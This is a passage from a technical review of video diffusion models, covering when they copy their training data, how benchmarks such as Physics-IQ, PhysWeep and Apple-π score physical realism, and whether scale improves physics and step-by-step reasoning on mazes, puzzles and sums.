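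Kamb and Ganguli tested the formula by giving it and a trained network the same starting noise. They first set the patch size at each stage of denoising to match the network. The formula then explained a median of 94 to 96 per cent of the variation in pixel values for the best-fitting network on each of four image collections. This is unusually strong evidence because the formula predicts individual pictures without training. It also reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in denoising, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so nothing coordinates the number of legs across the picture.

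The fit is weaker for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other. For one such network, the formula explained 77 per cent of the variation, compared with 48 per cent for the formula that copies whole images. Diffusion transformers rely on attention throughout. Neither Bonnaire and colleagues nor Kamb and Ganguli tested video, so applying their results to video means extrapolating from very small images.

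### What this predicts about scale

If the image results also hold for video, training on more distinct clips should delay copying, and training longer on the same clips should make it more likely. Results on subsets of UCF-101 fit the first prediction.

Marion and Wu compared image models with 3 million to 201 million parameters and found that larger ones began copying sooner but reached better quality before copying began. In the formulas of Bonnaire and colleagues, a wider network shortens the time to reach good quality and the time until copying starts by the same factor, so the ratio between the two depends only on the number of training images. A developer using a bigger model could therefore avoid copying by stopping training sooner, without giving up quality. Bonnaire and colleagues tested only three model sizes, from 1 million to 16 million parameters.

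A model's size also limits how much it can store. If the training set is large enough, a network cannot represent the jagged solution that memorises it, however long it trains. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) predicts this limit by finding the model size at which storing some of the examples gives a lower training loss than generalising. The prediction was accurate, but the tests used synthetic data.

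Copying in the face experiments began after the network had seen each image roughly 150,000 times, whereas a large video model sees most clips once or twice. The margin is probably much smaller in practice, because Bonnaire and colleagues used a slow optimiser and found that Adam, the usual choice, reaches both good samples and copying in far fewer steps. Valeo's 55-hour test made close to 200 passes, but it can't show where copying starts on video because the team did not search the output for copies.

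Duplicates are the main exception. In the optimal solution, a clip that appears 100 times in the collection gets 100 times the weight of a clip that appears once, whereas repeating the whole collection evenly leaves the weights unchanged. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) tests the effect of duplicates directly, using an image model trained on a standard collection with some pictures repeated between 2 and 800 times. Duplication turned pictures into stable points that repeated denoising returned to. One picture with 400 copies stayed stable up to a noise level of 1.62, compared with 0.14 for a picture that appeared once. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) finds that a model can memorise its duplicated images while still generalising on the rest.

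A bigger web collection therefore protects against copying only if the added clips are different. It may contain more copies of popular clips, and a larger model can store more of them. This would explain how LaVie could copy WebVid clips in a fifth of its worst-case videos despite training on another 25 million clips.

### New videos without new rules

The absence of copies is weak evidence that a model has learned a rule. The three-legged trousers match no training picture, yet every small patch of them looks right. If a video model worked similarly, with patches that extend through time, it could join a collision from one training clip to a bounce from another and produce a new clip. But a ball moving faster than any in training would match none of its patches, so the model would tend to generate slower motion instead. ByteDance's models did roughly this, but they used attention, so the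 patch theory may not explain it.

A model can also start copying its training data after learning only some of the rules. Favero and colleagues trained a text diffusion model on sentences from an artificial grammar, in which low-level rules govern neighbouring symbols and higher-level rules govern larger groups. With a moderate number of sentences, the model learned only the lowest levels before it began to copy. It needed a larger training set to learn the whole grammar before copying. Similarly, a video model trained on too few distinct clips might learn how surfaces and edges move between frames but start copying before it learns what happens when objects collide. If training stopped before copying began, a search for copied clips would not reveal that the model had not learned how objects collide.

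## Physics tests of released video generators

Unlike Kang and colleagues and the Harbin team, people who test released generators usually can't be certain whether a scene is familiar to the model. Most tests therefore simply check whether the video shows the right physical outcome. They give only indirect evidence on whether released generators also do well on familiar cases and badly on others.

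### Ways to score the physics in a video

One method is to film a real event, give the generator the opening, and compare its continuation with the film. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, the best-known test of this kind. The film provides a definite target, but some events could reasonably end in more than one way, and a generator loses marks for a valid ending that differs from the film. The comparison also doesn't check whether the video obeys physical laws such as conservation of energy or momentum.

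In other tests, such as VideoPhy, people judge whether a video looks physically possible. They can judge almost any event, but they don't measure the motion, so a ball that falls in a smooth arc at two-thirds of normal gravity may well pass.

PhyGenBench, with 160 text prompts covering many physical laws, and WorldModelBench, with 350 prompts, use a judging model instead of human raters. This is cheap, but the judge may be wrong. *PhysWeep* had a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rate the plausibility of 630 generated clips from 1 to 5. The ratings barely correlated with how well the motion fitted an equation (between −0.16 and 0.08 for the three generators). The model gave a 5 to a clip that dissolved into noise and a 1 to a clean fall. *PhysWeep* tested only one small judge on very plain simulated scenes, so other judges may do better.

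The most exact method is to track an object and fit an equation of motion to its path, as the Harbin team did with its lamps. It also works for the fewest kinds of scene, because splashes and smoke have no single path to fit, and there is nothing to measure if the object melts or vanishes halfway through the clip.

### Physics-IQ and visual realism

For Physics-IQ, Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 experiments in solid mechanics, fluids, optics, heat and magnetism. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a chain of falling dominoes. They filmed each experiment twice with three cameras, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A model receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a written description, and generates the remaining five seconds.

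A program then marks the pixels that change in the generated and real videos. The first of four measures compares where movement happens, the second where and when, and the third where and how much. The fourth is the average squared difference in pixel values. The regions of movement in two real takes of the same experiment overlap by only 68 per cent. Motamed and colleagues therefore scaled the score so that 100 represents the similarity between two real takes.

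The first scores, from January 2025, were low. Google's VideoPoet did best, scoring 29.5 when given several frames and 20.3 when given one. The extra frames show how fast things are already moving. The original Sora came last, with 10.0.

Sora's videos nevertheless looked the most real. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a real video and a generated one, correctly identified the generated one 55.6 per cent of the time for Sora and 86.9 per cent for one version of Google's Lumiere. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics score across the eight model versions, and concluded that the two are unrelated.

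Eight data points are too few to establish that. The measured correlation was −0.46, and with eight points even a correlation of 0.7 would fall just short of statistical significance. Sora's physics score was also low partly because it kept cutting to new shots, which the test counts as movement in the wrong place. The data do support the narrower conclusion that a realistic video can be physically wrong. When shown a burning match being lowered into water, Runway's Gen 3 produced a sharp, convincing video in which a candle suddenly appears and the match lights it.

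In early trials, Lumiere was given a video of balls colliding on a red pool table and immediately turned the table green, the more common colour. This failure looks much like the case-based behaviour in ByteDance's experiments.

### A repaired test and current scores

Because developers now use Physics-IQ to compare and improve their models, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked it for faults. Of the 198 videos used as targets, 69 had unclear prompts. Some described the experiment wrongly, and others left out something essential, such as the speed of a ball. In 59 videos, movement unrelated to the experiment counted towards the score. Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the prompts, removed the stray movement, and gave each clip its own score:

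s = ¼ · [c(S/S′) + c(T/T′) + c(W/W′) + c(E′/E)]

S, T and W are the three overlaps between the generated video and the film, and E is the pixel error. The primed letters are the same quantities for the second real take, and c caps each ratio at 1. The pixel error now makes up a quarter of the score. In the original formula, tripling it from 0.01 to 0.03 lowered the score by only two points.

These repairs changed the ranking of the six models tested. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, and Sora 2 rose from last to fifth. Sora 2's results also show that factors other than physics can greatly affect a score. With the original test and prompts, it scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025 but averaged 12.7 in April 2026. That 30-point drop is about three times the gap between the best and worst of the six models on the repaired test. Better prompts doubled the April score to 25.3, largely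 because they reduced unwanted camera movement.

Scores have risen a good deal since the first results. On the original scoring, *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports 43.8 from a single image and 59.7 from video for NVIDIA's largest Cosmos 3 model, about double the best scores of January 2025. On the repaired test, *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports 45.5 from a single image, the highest of 17 models in September 2026. In October, *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reported 45.8 from an image and 52.1 from video, after choosing the most promising of ten attempts at each clip. The best generators are therefore about halfway to the similarity of two real takes.

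### PhysWeep: asking for a particular gravity

Physics-IQ can't show whether a model follows a law beyond familiar values, because each experiment has only one setting. *PhysWeep* varies a physical quantity in the prompt, using both usual and unusual values, and measures the value that appears in the video. For gravity, the usual values ran from 5 to 15 metres per second squared, and the unusual ones were 1.6, 3, 20 and 25. For a pendulum's frequency, the usual values ran from 2 to 5 radians per second, and the unusual ones went as low as 0.5 and as high as 12. The researchers chose these ranges by judging what is common in ordinary video.

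The researchers tested LTX-Video, CogVideoX-5B and DynamiCrafter. They gave each model a prompt specifying the motion and a first frame showing a plain disc. A program tracked the disc and fitted the relevant equation to its path, and the researchers kept only clips in which the equation explained at least 80 per cent of the variation in that path. As a check, they ran simulated clips through the same program, which recovered the true values almost perfectly.

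The test compares two kinds of failure. If θ is the requested value and θ̂ the value in the video, then

clamping: θ̂ = min(θ, θ_edge)

reversion: θ̂ = α·θ + (1 − α)·θ₀

A clamping model follows the request up to the limit of the range covered by its training data, and stays at that limit when the request goes beyond it. This is one form of the case-based behaviour that Kang and colleagues described. A reverting model's output shifts towards one default, such as Earth's gravity.

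Eight combinations of model and quantity had enough usable clips with unusual values to compare the two formulas, and neither formula predicted the results in any of them. The requested values had little effect on the measured ones. If a generator followed requests exactly, a graph of measured against requested gravity would have a slope of 1. Within the usual range, the slopes were −0.02 for LTX-Video, 0.07 for CogVideoX and −0.03 for DynamiCrafter, and all three confidence intervals excluded 1.

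The random seed, the number that fixes the starting noise, often determined the motion. With one seed, CogVideoX made the disc accelerate downwards at about 11.4 metres per second squared, whatever value between 5 and 15 the prompt requested. With another, the acceleration was about 7.1. The seed accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in five of the eight combinations. But it accounted for only 34 per cent for DynamiCrafter's falling disc and 18 per cent for its sliding disc, the two combinations with the most usable clips at unusual values, so the pattern is less general than the clearest examples suggest.

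The low yield limits the conclusions much more. Adding up the clips listed in the paper's appendix gives 152 usable ones out of 1,070:

| Motion | Quantity varied | Clips generated | Usable clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling disc | Gravity | 150 | 77 |
| Disc on a slope | Friction | 144 | 47 |
| Bouncing ball | Bounciness | 234 | 26 |
| Pendulum | Frequency or damping | 350 | 2 |
| Mass on a spring | Stiffness | 192 | 0 |

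The test therefore provides no evidence about pendulums or springs, whose clips *PhysWeep* describes as too short to identify the motion. Even for the other three, the researchers kept only the videos that fit the equation. CogVideoX produced no usable clip of a disc on a slope. The plain scenes may be part of the reason, because *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* obtained usable paths from more realistic scenes.

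The experiment also provides little evidence about extrapolation. Clamping can only be detected in a model that follows requests inside the familiar range, and these models didn't. They may have failed to connect a number in a prompt with the speed of a fall, which is a weakness in following instructions more than in physics. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by showing their models the motion itself.

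A smaller experiment came closer to that. The researchers gave DynamiCrafter the first frame of the fall and one from the middle, so the two frames showed how far the disc should drop. In every usable clip the disc hardly accelerated, whatever the true gravity. This is better evidence of a failure to reproduce the physics, but it comes from one older model that makes clips of only 16 frames.

### Apple-π: single laws and chained laws

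Kang and colleagues found that models handled new combinations better after training on more combinations. *Apple-π* (2026) offers a similar but rougher test for released models. Some of its 400 scenes cover gravity, momentum and Newton's first law separately, and others chain them, for example when an object slides down a slope and flies off the end. Simulations make up 243 of the scenes, and the rest are filmed.

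Each model receives a first frame labelled with masses, speeds and angles. It has five tasks: copy the labels, isolate the objects, choose the right formula from four, show the scene at a given moment, and generate the whole motion. A judging model, Gemini 3 Flash, marks the answers, and where an exact answer exists, a program also compares the objects' positions or paths with it. These are the scores for the five video generators, out of 1. The single-law column averages the three separate laws, and the last column covers only the task of generating the motion:

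| Model | Single laws | Chained laws | Simulated scenes | Filmed scenes | Motion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Three of the models scored about 0.1 lower when laws were chained, and the other two scored about the same. *Apple-π* attributes the drop to difficulty in carrying an object's position and speed from one law to the next. That may be right, but VBVR-Wan2.2 and HunyuanVideo scored lower on gravity alone than on chained laws, which is hard to explain if chaining is the main difficulty. Newton's first law, where objects stay still or move steadily, also raises the single-law average for most of the models.

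The first four columns average all five tasks, so they mix physics with reading and writing. Wan 2.2 scored 0.009 on choosing a formula from four options. Random guessing would score about 0.25, so the model was probably failing to write a legible answer.

All five models did worse on filmed scenes than on simulated ones, by 0.03 to 0.09. A likely cause is that objects are harder to pick out and follow in a real room than in a clean simulation. Familiarity alone should have made the filmed scenes easier, since generators train largely on filmed video.

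### Do larger versions do better?

Developers often release one generator in several sizes, which offers a rough test of whether scale improves physics. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* collects scores on the repaired Physics-IQ test for two such families, NVIDIA's Cosmos and Alibaba's Wan:

| Model | Parameters | From one image | From video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Edge, expanded prompts | smallest version | 32.7 | 33.3 |
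| Cosmos 3 Nano, expanded prompts | 16 billion | 37.3 | 46.5 |
| Cosmos 3 Super, expanded prompts | 64 billion | 42.7 | 48.0 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano, ordinary prompts | 16 billion | 30.2 | 38.8 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 2 billion | 30.7 | 37.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 5 billion | 27.7 | not available |
| Wan 2.2 | 14 billion | 32.2 | not available |

Within each family and generation, the larger version scored higher. When models started from a single image, quadrupling the parameters added 5.4 points for Cosmos 3, and nearly tripling them added 4.5 for Wan. When they started from video, the step from Nano to Super added only 1.6 points, about twice the usual spread between repeated runs. One possible reason is that size helps a model work out from a still image what is about to happen, but helps less once the opening frames show the motion. But the step from Edge to Nano doesn't fit this explanation, because it brought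 a much larger gain from video than from an image.

The set-up of the test affects scores as much as model size does. When generating video from an image, Nano scored about seven points higher with expanded prompts, which a language model had rewritten in NVIDIA's preferred format, than with ordinary ones. Making Nano four times larger would raise its score by less. The wording may not explain the whole gain, because the expanded-prompt runs also used particular sampling settings, and Rädsch and colleagues gained only about one point when they had a language model rewrite Nano's prompts. With ordinary prompts, Nano was level with the older Cosmos 2.5, which has an eighth of its parameters.

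Model size is also a poor predictor of score across families. In the tests by Rädsch and colleagues, HunyuanVideo 1.5 (8.3 billion parameters) scored 33.4 with the improved prompts, Wan 2.2 (14 billion) scored 32.2, and Cosmos 3 Nano (16 billion) scored 29.1.

Model size makes almost no difference on WorldModelBench. The two Wan models scored 8.24 and 8.28 out of 10. For obeying physics, they scored 4.35 and 4.45 out of 5, with a spread between runs of up to 0.10. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a larger model to show an advantage. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* measured falling objects directly and found that larger versions can do worse.

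The comparisons so far suggest that a larger version of the same generator usually comes somewhat closer to the filmed outcome, but none of them isolates the effect of the number of parameters. Developers may also train the larger and smaller versions on different data, for different lengths of time and with different design choices. For example, the larger Wan model specialises in animating images, while the smaller one also generates video from text alone.

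### Training for physics after pretraining

Further training aimed at physics can match the gain from using a much larger model. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* adds extra tokens to Cosmos 3 Nano, a released generator. The tokens start with a forecast of the scene made by the video encoder V-JEPA 2, and during further training the generator learns to bring them closer to what actually happens. This adds 0.45 per cent to the model's parameters and raises its score from 37.3 to 43.6. The paper says this surpasses the larger Cosmos 3 Super, which scored 42.7, but the 0.9-point lead is about the size of the spread between runs.

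Training the smaller Wan model on the same data without the extra tokens barely improved it, so more physical scenes alone were not enough. But the tokens improved that model by only 1.5 points, compared with 6.2 for the larger one.

*StrucPhysVideo* relies more on data. Its developers selected clips that show physical processes and wrote captions describing each contact, movement and change of shape in order. The resulting model scored 2.8 points higher than Cosmos 3 Super with less than half as many parameters (about 30 billion). The captions may not explain the whole difference, because the model also has a different design and uses a private collection of clips.

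Gains of this kind don't always carry over to another test. *Phantom* (2026), which trains a generator to predict a scene's physical state along with its appearance, raised the score for physical common sense by 50.4 per cent on VideoPhy but by only 2.6 per cent on the newer VideoPhy-2. *Apple-π* tested VBVR-Wan2.2, which is Wan 2.2 with extra training on visual reasoning tasks. The model scored 0.11 higher than the original on average, but nearly all of the net gain came from copying labels and isolating objects.

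Researchers have also begun to use physics measurements as a reward. Some reward a model during training for making objects fall correctly, although *PhysWeep* points out that this work covers only gravity. A reward can also improve results without further training of the model. The Cosmos 3 developers had their largest model generate several videos for each test and kept the one that scored highest on a reward based on V-JEPA 2. This raised its original Physics-IQ score from 43.8 to 48.9 when generating from an image, and from 59.7 to 63.4 when generating from video, so the model could evidently already produce better outcomes than it usually did.

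A model may also score well because it has already seen the test experiments. In a side experiment, *World Models Need a Physical Registry* trained the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos 2.5 on the centre camera's videos of the 66 Physics-IQ experiments and tested it on the left and right cameras' videos. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 41.3 when starting from an image, compared with about 31 for the released model on the full test, which nearly closed the gap to Cosmos 3 Super. The model may have learned something general about physics from the 66 clips, but it had also been trained on each experiment from another angle and could have memorised the outcome. Physics-IQ's videos have been public since January 2025, so any newer generator trained on web video may have had the same advantage.

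## Mazes, puzzles and sums: does reasoning in video improve with scale?

Researchers have used mazes, puzzles and sums to test whether video models can reason, which here means reaching a solution through correct steps shown in successive frames. A newly generated random maze is very unlikely to be in a model's training data, whereas the filmed experiments in a physics test may be. A program can also check each move through the maze against an explicit rule.

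### What Veo 3 did without special training

The best-known case that video models can reason is Google DeepMind's *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). The team gave Google's generator Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, then checked whether the eight-second video it produced completed the task. "Zero-shot" means that nobody had trained or adapted the model for these tasks. The team generated 18,384 videos. They gave 62 tasks a quick trial of 12 videos each, and put seven through a fuller test that included the older Veo 2.

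In the quick trials, Veo 3 sharpened a blurred picture in all 12 videos and completed a four-by-four Sudoku in eight. It led a mouse through a maze to cheese in two, and popped numbered bubbles in the right order in one. In the fuller maze test, the model had to slide a red circle to a green one without crossing a wall, and a program checked the path. Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of the five-by-five mazes within ten attempts. Veo 2 solved 14 per cent, and failed mostly because it made illegal moves early on.

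Allowing ten attempts raises the score greatly. If all the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model with a 14 per cent chance on each attempt would solve 78 per cent within ten. Real mazes differ in difficulty, so the success rate on a single attempt is probably higher than 14 per cent. In another test, Veo 3 had to line up all the animals in a picture, and it got the number right within ten attempts for up to 93 per cent of pictures. Randomly guessing a number from one to nine would succeed within ten attempts 69 per cent of the time. More attempts don't help when the model makes the same mistake each time. On visual analogies that involved reflecting or rotating an object, both models did worse than chance, and taking a majority vote over more attempts lowered the score.

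Wiedemer and colleagues compare Veo 3 to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that could attempt many tasks from a prompt but often did worse than specialised systems. They expect video models to improve as language models did, and cite the progress from Veo 2 to Veo 3 in about half a year. The paper doesn't give the model size, training data or compute for either version, so this comparison can't show whether scale caused the improvement.

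Without the training data, outsiders also can't check how unfamiliar the tasks were. The scoring was lenient too, as the researchers judged the 62 quick trials themselves and took any success rate above zero as a sign that the model had the ability. They reply that their scores are a lower bound, because a better prompt might do better. On a test of completing symmetrical patterns, the best of ten prompts beat the worst by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and by 64 for random patterns. This supports their point, but it also means that some of the success depends on people finding a good prompt.

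### Answers from a language model

A more serious objection is that the video model may not have solved the problems itself. In Google's interface, a language model rewrites each prompt before the video generator receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that the Sudoku solution probably came from this rewriter. They also gave the pictures for the maze, symmetry and robot-navigation tasks to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, and it could not reliably solve them. This is fairly good evidence that Veo 3 solved the mazes itself, but the test didn't cover most of the other tasks.

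Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel is All You Need*, tested the prompt rewriter's role directly. They showed five video generators a card with a printed question and an empty answer box, and told them only to complete the task on the card. The questions ranged from copying a string of characters to arithmetic and general knowledge. Without a rewriter, no generator got more than 1.4 per cent right. With one, MiniMax-H3 reached 98.3 per cent and Wan 3.0 reached 83.3. The Wan 3.0 comparison changed only the rewriter setting and used the same card, prompt and random seed. In a further test on the other four models, the team deleted only the answer from the rewritten prompt, and accuracy on the arithmetic and factual questions fell to zero.

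In these tests, the generators were writing out answers that a language model had found. The result may not extend to mazes, since a path is harder to put into a prompt than a word or number. Chu and colleagues also did not test Veo 3. Even so, any benchmark that leaves the rewriter on partly tests a language model.

Telling a generator the answer does not always produce a correct video. *RULER-Bench* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) added the expected outcome to Sora 2's prompts for scenes based on a hypothetical premise. Sora 2's score for following the scene's rules rose from 41 to 63 out of 100, so it still often failed to show the stated outcome.

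### Reaching the goal without breaking the rules

Without such help, the best model on RULER-Bench was Veo 3.1. Its videos scored 87 for visual quality but only 49 for following the rules, as marked by a language model using checklists. On games, no model scored above 20 for following the rules. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a best overall score of 0.56 out of 1, for Sora 2, on Gen-ViRe, a set of 72 prompts. Sora 2 scored 0.77 on planning everyday tasks but 0.47 on algorithms and logic. For some tasks, the judging model was given only the final frame, so a video could break the rules along the way and still score well.

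A newer test, presented by He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VGI-Bench*, multiplies a score for reaching the goal by a score for obeying the rules:

score = C · (1/m) · Σ_i 1/(1 + x_i)

C is how fully the video completes the task, m is the number of rules, and x_i counts the violations of rule i. A model that leaves the scene almost unchanged breaks few rules but gets little for completion. Seedance 2.0, from ByteDance, had the best overall score, 51 out of 100, and MiniMax-H3 led on structured puzzles with 50.6. A video that reaches the goal but breaks one of four rules once still gets 87.5 per cent of the marks, so these scores don't mean that the models solved half the tasks. The researchers accepted a type of task only if, in a trial, at least one current generator solved an easy example and at least one failed, so middling scores partly reflect how they chose the tasks.

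The strictest results are much lower. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ViDecide*, count a puzzle as solved only if the video reaches the goal and every move is legal. Their tests include FlowFree, in which the player joins matching dots with paths that don't cross, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Although they relaxed the standard for released generators, accepting longer solutions and minor errors, these solved very few puzzles:

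| Model | FlowFree | Sokoban | Six planning puzzles | Robot block tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5, as released | 0% | 5% | 20% | 7% |
| Veo 3.1, as released | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Wan 2.2 (5 billion parameters), trained on the puzzles, all frames at once | 1% | 51% | 22% | 43% |
| The same model, trained to generate one frame at a time | 78% | 83% | 75% | 70% |
| A 132-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, one frame at a time | 59% | 74% | not tested | not tested |

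The scores in the first two rows are rough, because each comes from only 20 to 30 puzzles. A model that solves none of 20 could still have a true success rate of one in seven. Even so, a small model trained on the right puzzles did far better than the best commercial generators, so the failures of released generators are weak evidence of how much model size matters for this kind of task.

Most video diffusion models denoise all the frames of a clip together. Zhang and colleagues instead had the model finish each frame before starting the next, and stop when it drew a frame with a red border. This raised success on FlowFree from 1 to 78 per cent with the same model size, data and training budget.

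They also changed the noise levels used in training:

t = s·t′ / (1 + (s − 1)·t′)

Here t′ is the usual noise level, from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise, and s sets how far to shift it. With s = 10, a level of 0.5 becomes 0.91. At low noise the next move is already visible, and the model only has to sharpen the picture. At high noise it has to work out the move. On the robot tasks, where the model generated several frames at a time, the shift raised success from 2.6 to 73.9 per cent. This is some of the clearest evidence that appearance can dominate the usual training loss, and that changing the loss's emphasis can matter more than adding parameters.

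In an earlier study, *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training that rewards correct solutions had a smaller effect, with gains of 3 to 6 per cent on mazes, FlowFree and Sokoban.

Zhang and colleagues also tested puzzles larger than any in the training set, which had Sokoban puzzles with up to three boxes. The frame-by-frame model solved 51 per cent of puzzles with four boxes and 37 per cent with five, while the all-at-once version solved 0 and 2 per cent. The researchers then found successful continuations from the points where the model had gone wrong on training puzzles, and trained it to make those moves instead. Success rose to 74 per cent with four boxes and 54 per cent with five.

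They suggest that the model has learned transferable rules. This is plausible for legal moves, because copying the most similar training solution would rarely solve a board with an extra box. But whether a push is legal depends on only a few neighbouring squares, which look the same on any board, so the test is closer to combining familiar parts in a new way than to predicting the motion of a ball that moves faster than any in training. New layouts were harder. The model that generated several frames at a time solved 74 to 98 per cent of Tower of Hanoi puzzles in the layouts used for training, but 18 per cent when the puzzles had four pads instead of three.

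### More clips of the same tasks

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) measures how reasoning changes with the amount of training data. Its developers wrote programs that generated a million training clips for 100 kinds of task, such as navigation, sorting and completing patterns. They trained small add-on matrices for the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 on up to half of these clips. Then they tested it on new examples of 50 familiar kinds of task and on 50 kinds that were not in the training set. Programs marked the videos out of 1:

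| Training clips | Familiar kinds of task | New kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| 50,000 | 0.576 | 0.522 |
| 100,000 | 0.701 | 0.545 |
| 200,000 | 0.767 | 0.611 |
| 300,000 | 0.763 | 0.601 |
| 400,000 | 0.771 | 0.593 |
| 500,000 | 0.760 | 0.610 |
| People, for comparison | 0.960 | 0.988 |

The first 50,000 clips helped slightly more on new kinds of task than on familiar ones. Much of that early gain may have come from the model following instructions more closely. In the examples shown, the original model often rearranged parts of the scene it should have left alone, and the trained model did so less, which would help on almost any task. The next 150,000 clips helped about twice as much on familiar tasks as on new ones, and after that neither score improved. By the end, the gap between the two scores had grown from 0.08 to 0.15.

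The paper attributes the plateau to the design of current video models. That may be right, but every run used the same model and the same size of add-on, and the extra clips came from the same 100 kinds of task. Similarly, in the ball experiments, denser coverage of a familiar range did little to improve results outside it, while a wider variety of combinations helped. Varying the number of kinds of task, or the size of the model, would help to show whether the plateau comes from the model's design, its size or too little variety in the tasks.

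The scores also include partial credit. In one task, the model must take a coloured dot to a key and then to the matching door, and a video that never reaches the door can still earn 65 per cent of the marks. Zhang and colleagues gave no partial credit on their six planning puzzles, and the model trained on 500,000 clips succeeded only 11.3 per cent of the time, even by the relaxed standard for released generators. A 5-billion-parameter model from the follow-up project *VBVR-Pro* (2026), whose training added rewards from rule-checking programs, succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time.

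### Models that calculate in pixels

Chu and colleagues provide the best evidence on model size. After finding that released generators could not answer questions on a card, they trained their own from scratch, with 7.6 million to 458 million parameters. These models have no text encoder and take no prompt. They receive a picture of the problem and draw the next step on it. The new picture becomes the input for the following step, so the picture is the model's only memory. In a sum, each frame might add one intermediate result, until the model writes the answer in a space at the bottom.

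The researchers measured the error per step by giving the model a correct picture and asking for the next one. On text tasks, a step counts as wrong if any character is wrong. In curve tracing, where the model must follow one of several crossing lines, a step is wrong if the newly drawn part overlaps too little with the correct one (less than 80 per cent of their combined area). They trained five models of each size, with different random seeds, and fitted the median errors of all but the largest size:

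text tasks: ε = 49.6 · N^(−0.360)

curve tracing: ε = 111 · N^(−0.340)

Here ε is the error per step and N is the number of parameters. Halving the error takes about seven times as many parameters on text tasks and nearly eight times as many on curve tracing. Neither formula has a constant for irreducible loss, which makes more sense here than for web video because each next step has a correct answer, so the error could in principle fall to zero.

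| Task | Predicted error for 458 million parameters | Measured error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.0381 | 0.0374 | −2% |
| Curve tracing | 0.1259 | 0.1359 | +8% |

The text error fell from 0.064 to 0.037 between the two largest models, almost exactly as predicted. The close match is partly luck, since the 90 per cent interval for the difference runs from −26 to +23 per cent. But this forecast is more impressive than one with a similar percentage error in a video model's total loss, because scale can't change most of that loss. On curve tracing, the largest model achieved about 85 per cent of the predicted gain.

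The extrapolation covers only a 3.5-fold increase in model size, and the researchers left two other visual tasks out of the fit because models with 33 million parameters had already nearly mastered them. Most of the test problems were also new examples of familiar kinds. For instance, the test expressions had four operations, and the training expressions had one to four. The factual questions went a little further, because they required the models to combine facts about invented people in ways that training had covered only for other people. The law therefore describes increasing reliability at familiar kinds of reasoning and provides little evidence about whether the models can extrapolate to unfamiliar kinds.

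Finding out whether reasoning improves with scale also depends on measuring the steps themselves, because validation error can be a poor indicator of reasoning, as it was in *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*.

### How a smooth law can look like a sudden ability

A model that makes few errors per step can still fail most long problems. If each step fails independently with probability ε, the chance of completing n steps without an error is

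P = (1 − ε)^n

With the measured errors on text tasks, this gives:

| Parameters | Error per step | Success over 3 steps | Over 10 steps | Over 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 million | 0.174 | 56% | 15% | 0.3% |
| 130 million | 0.064 | 82% | 52% | 14% |
| 458 million | 0.037 | 89% | 69% | 32% |

Between the first two rows, the error per step falls by less than two-thirds, but success over 30 steps rises more than fortyfold. A test that counts only completed 30-step problems would show almost no ability in the smallest model and clear ability in the next, even though the error per step had fallen smoothly.

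The calculation is only an illustration, because the text error is an average over several tasks. Steps also may not fail independently. If the mistakes cluster in a few hard problems, more of the others will have no errors, and overall success will be higher than the formula predicts. But small flaws in the model's own drawings could make later steps harder than steps that start from a clean picture.

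Experimental results on three-step word problems fit the pattern. Models with 7.6, 33 and 130 million parameters solved 3.7, 47.8 and 78.6 per cent of them. Chu and colleagues compare this rise to the abilities that seem to emerge suddenly in large language models. If the three steps are equally hard and fail independently, these results imply errors per step of about 67, 22 and 8 per cent. Each roughly fourfold increase in size cut the error to about a third, so the error fell steadily, as a power law with an exponent of about 0.76. This evidence is weaker than the fitted laws because it covers only three model sizes and the step errors are inferred from the final answers.

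Compounding errors alone do not make success rise steeply with model size, however. When the error per step, ε, is small, the chance P of solving a problem with n steps is close to e^(−nε). Raising P from 10 to 90 per cent requires cutting ε about 22-fold, whether the problem has 10 steps or 100. If ε falls as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.36, this takes about 5,000 times as many parameters. With an exponent of 0.76, it takes about 60 times as many. Success on longer problems starts to rise at larger model sizes, but it rises no more steeply on a logarithmic scale. A jump within a tenfold increase in size would need a step error that falls unusually fast, or some other cause. The threshold for pushing objects in Meta's robot models may be such a case, because it seems to depend more on predicting one contact correctly than on a long chain of steps.

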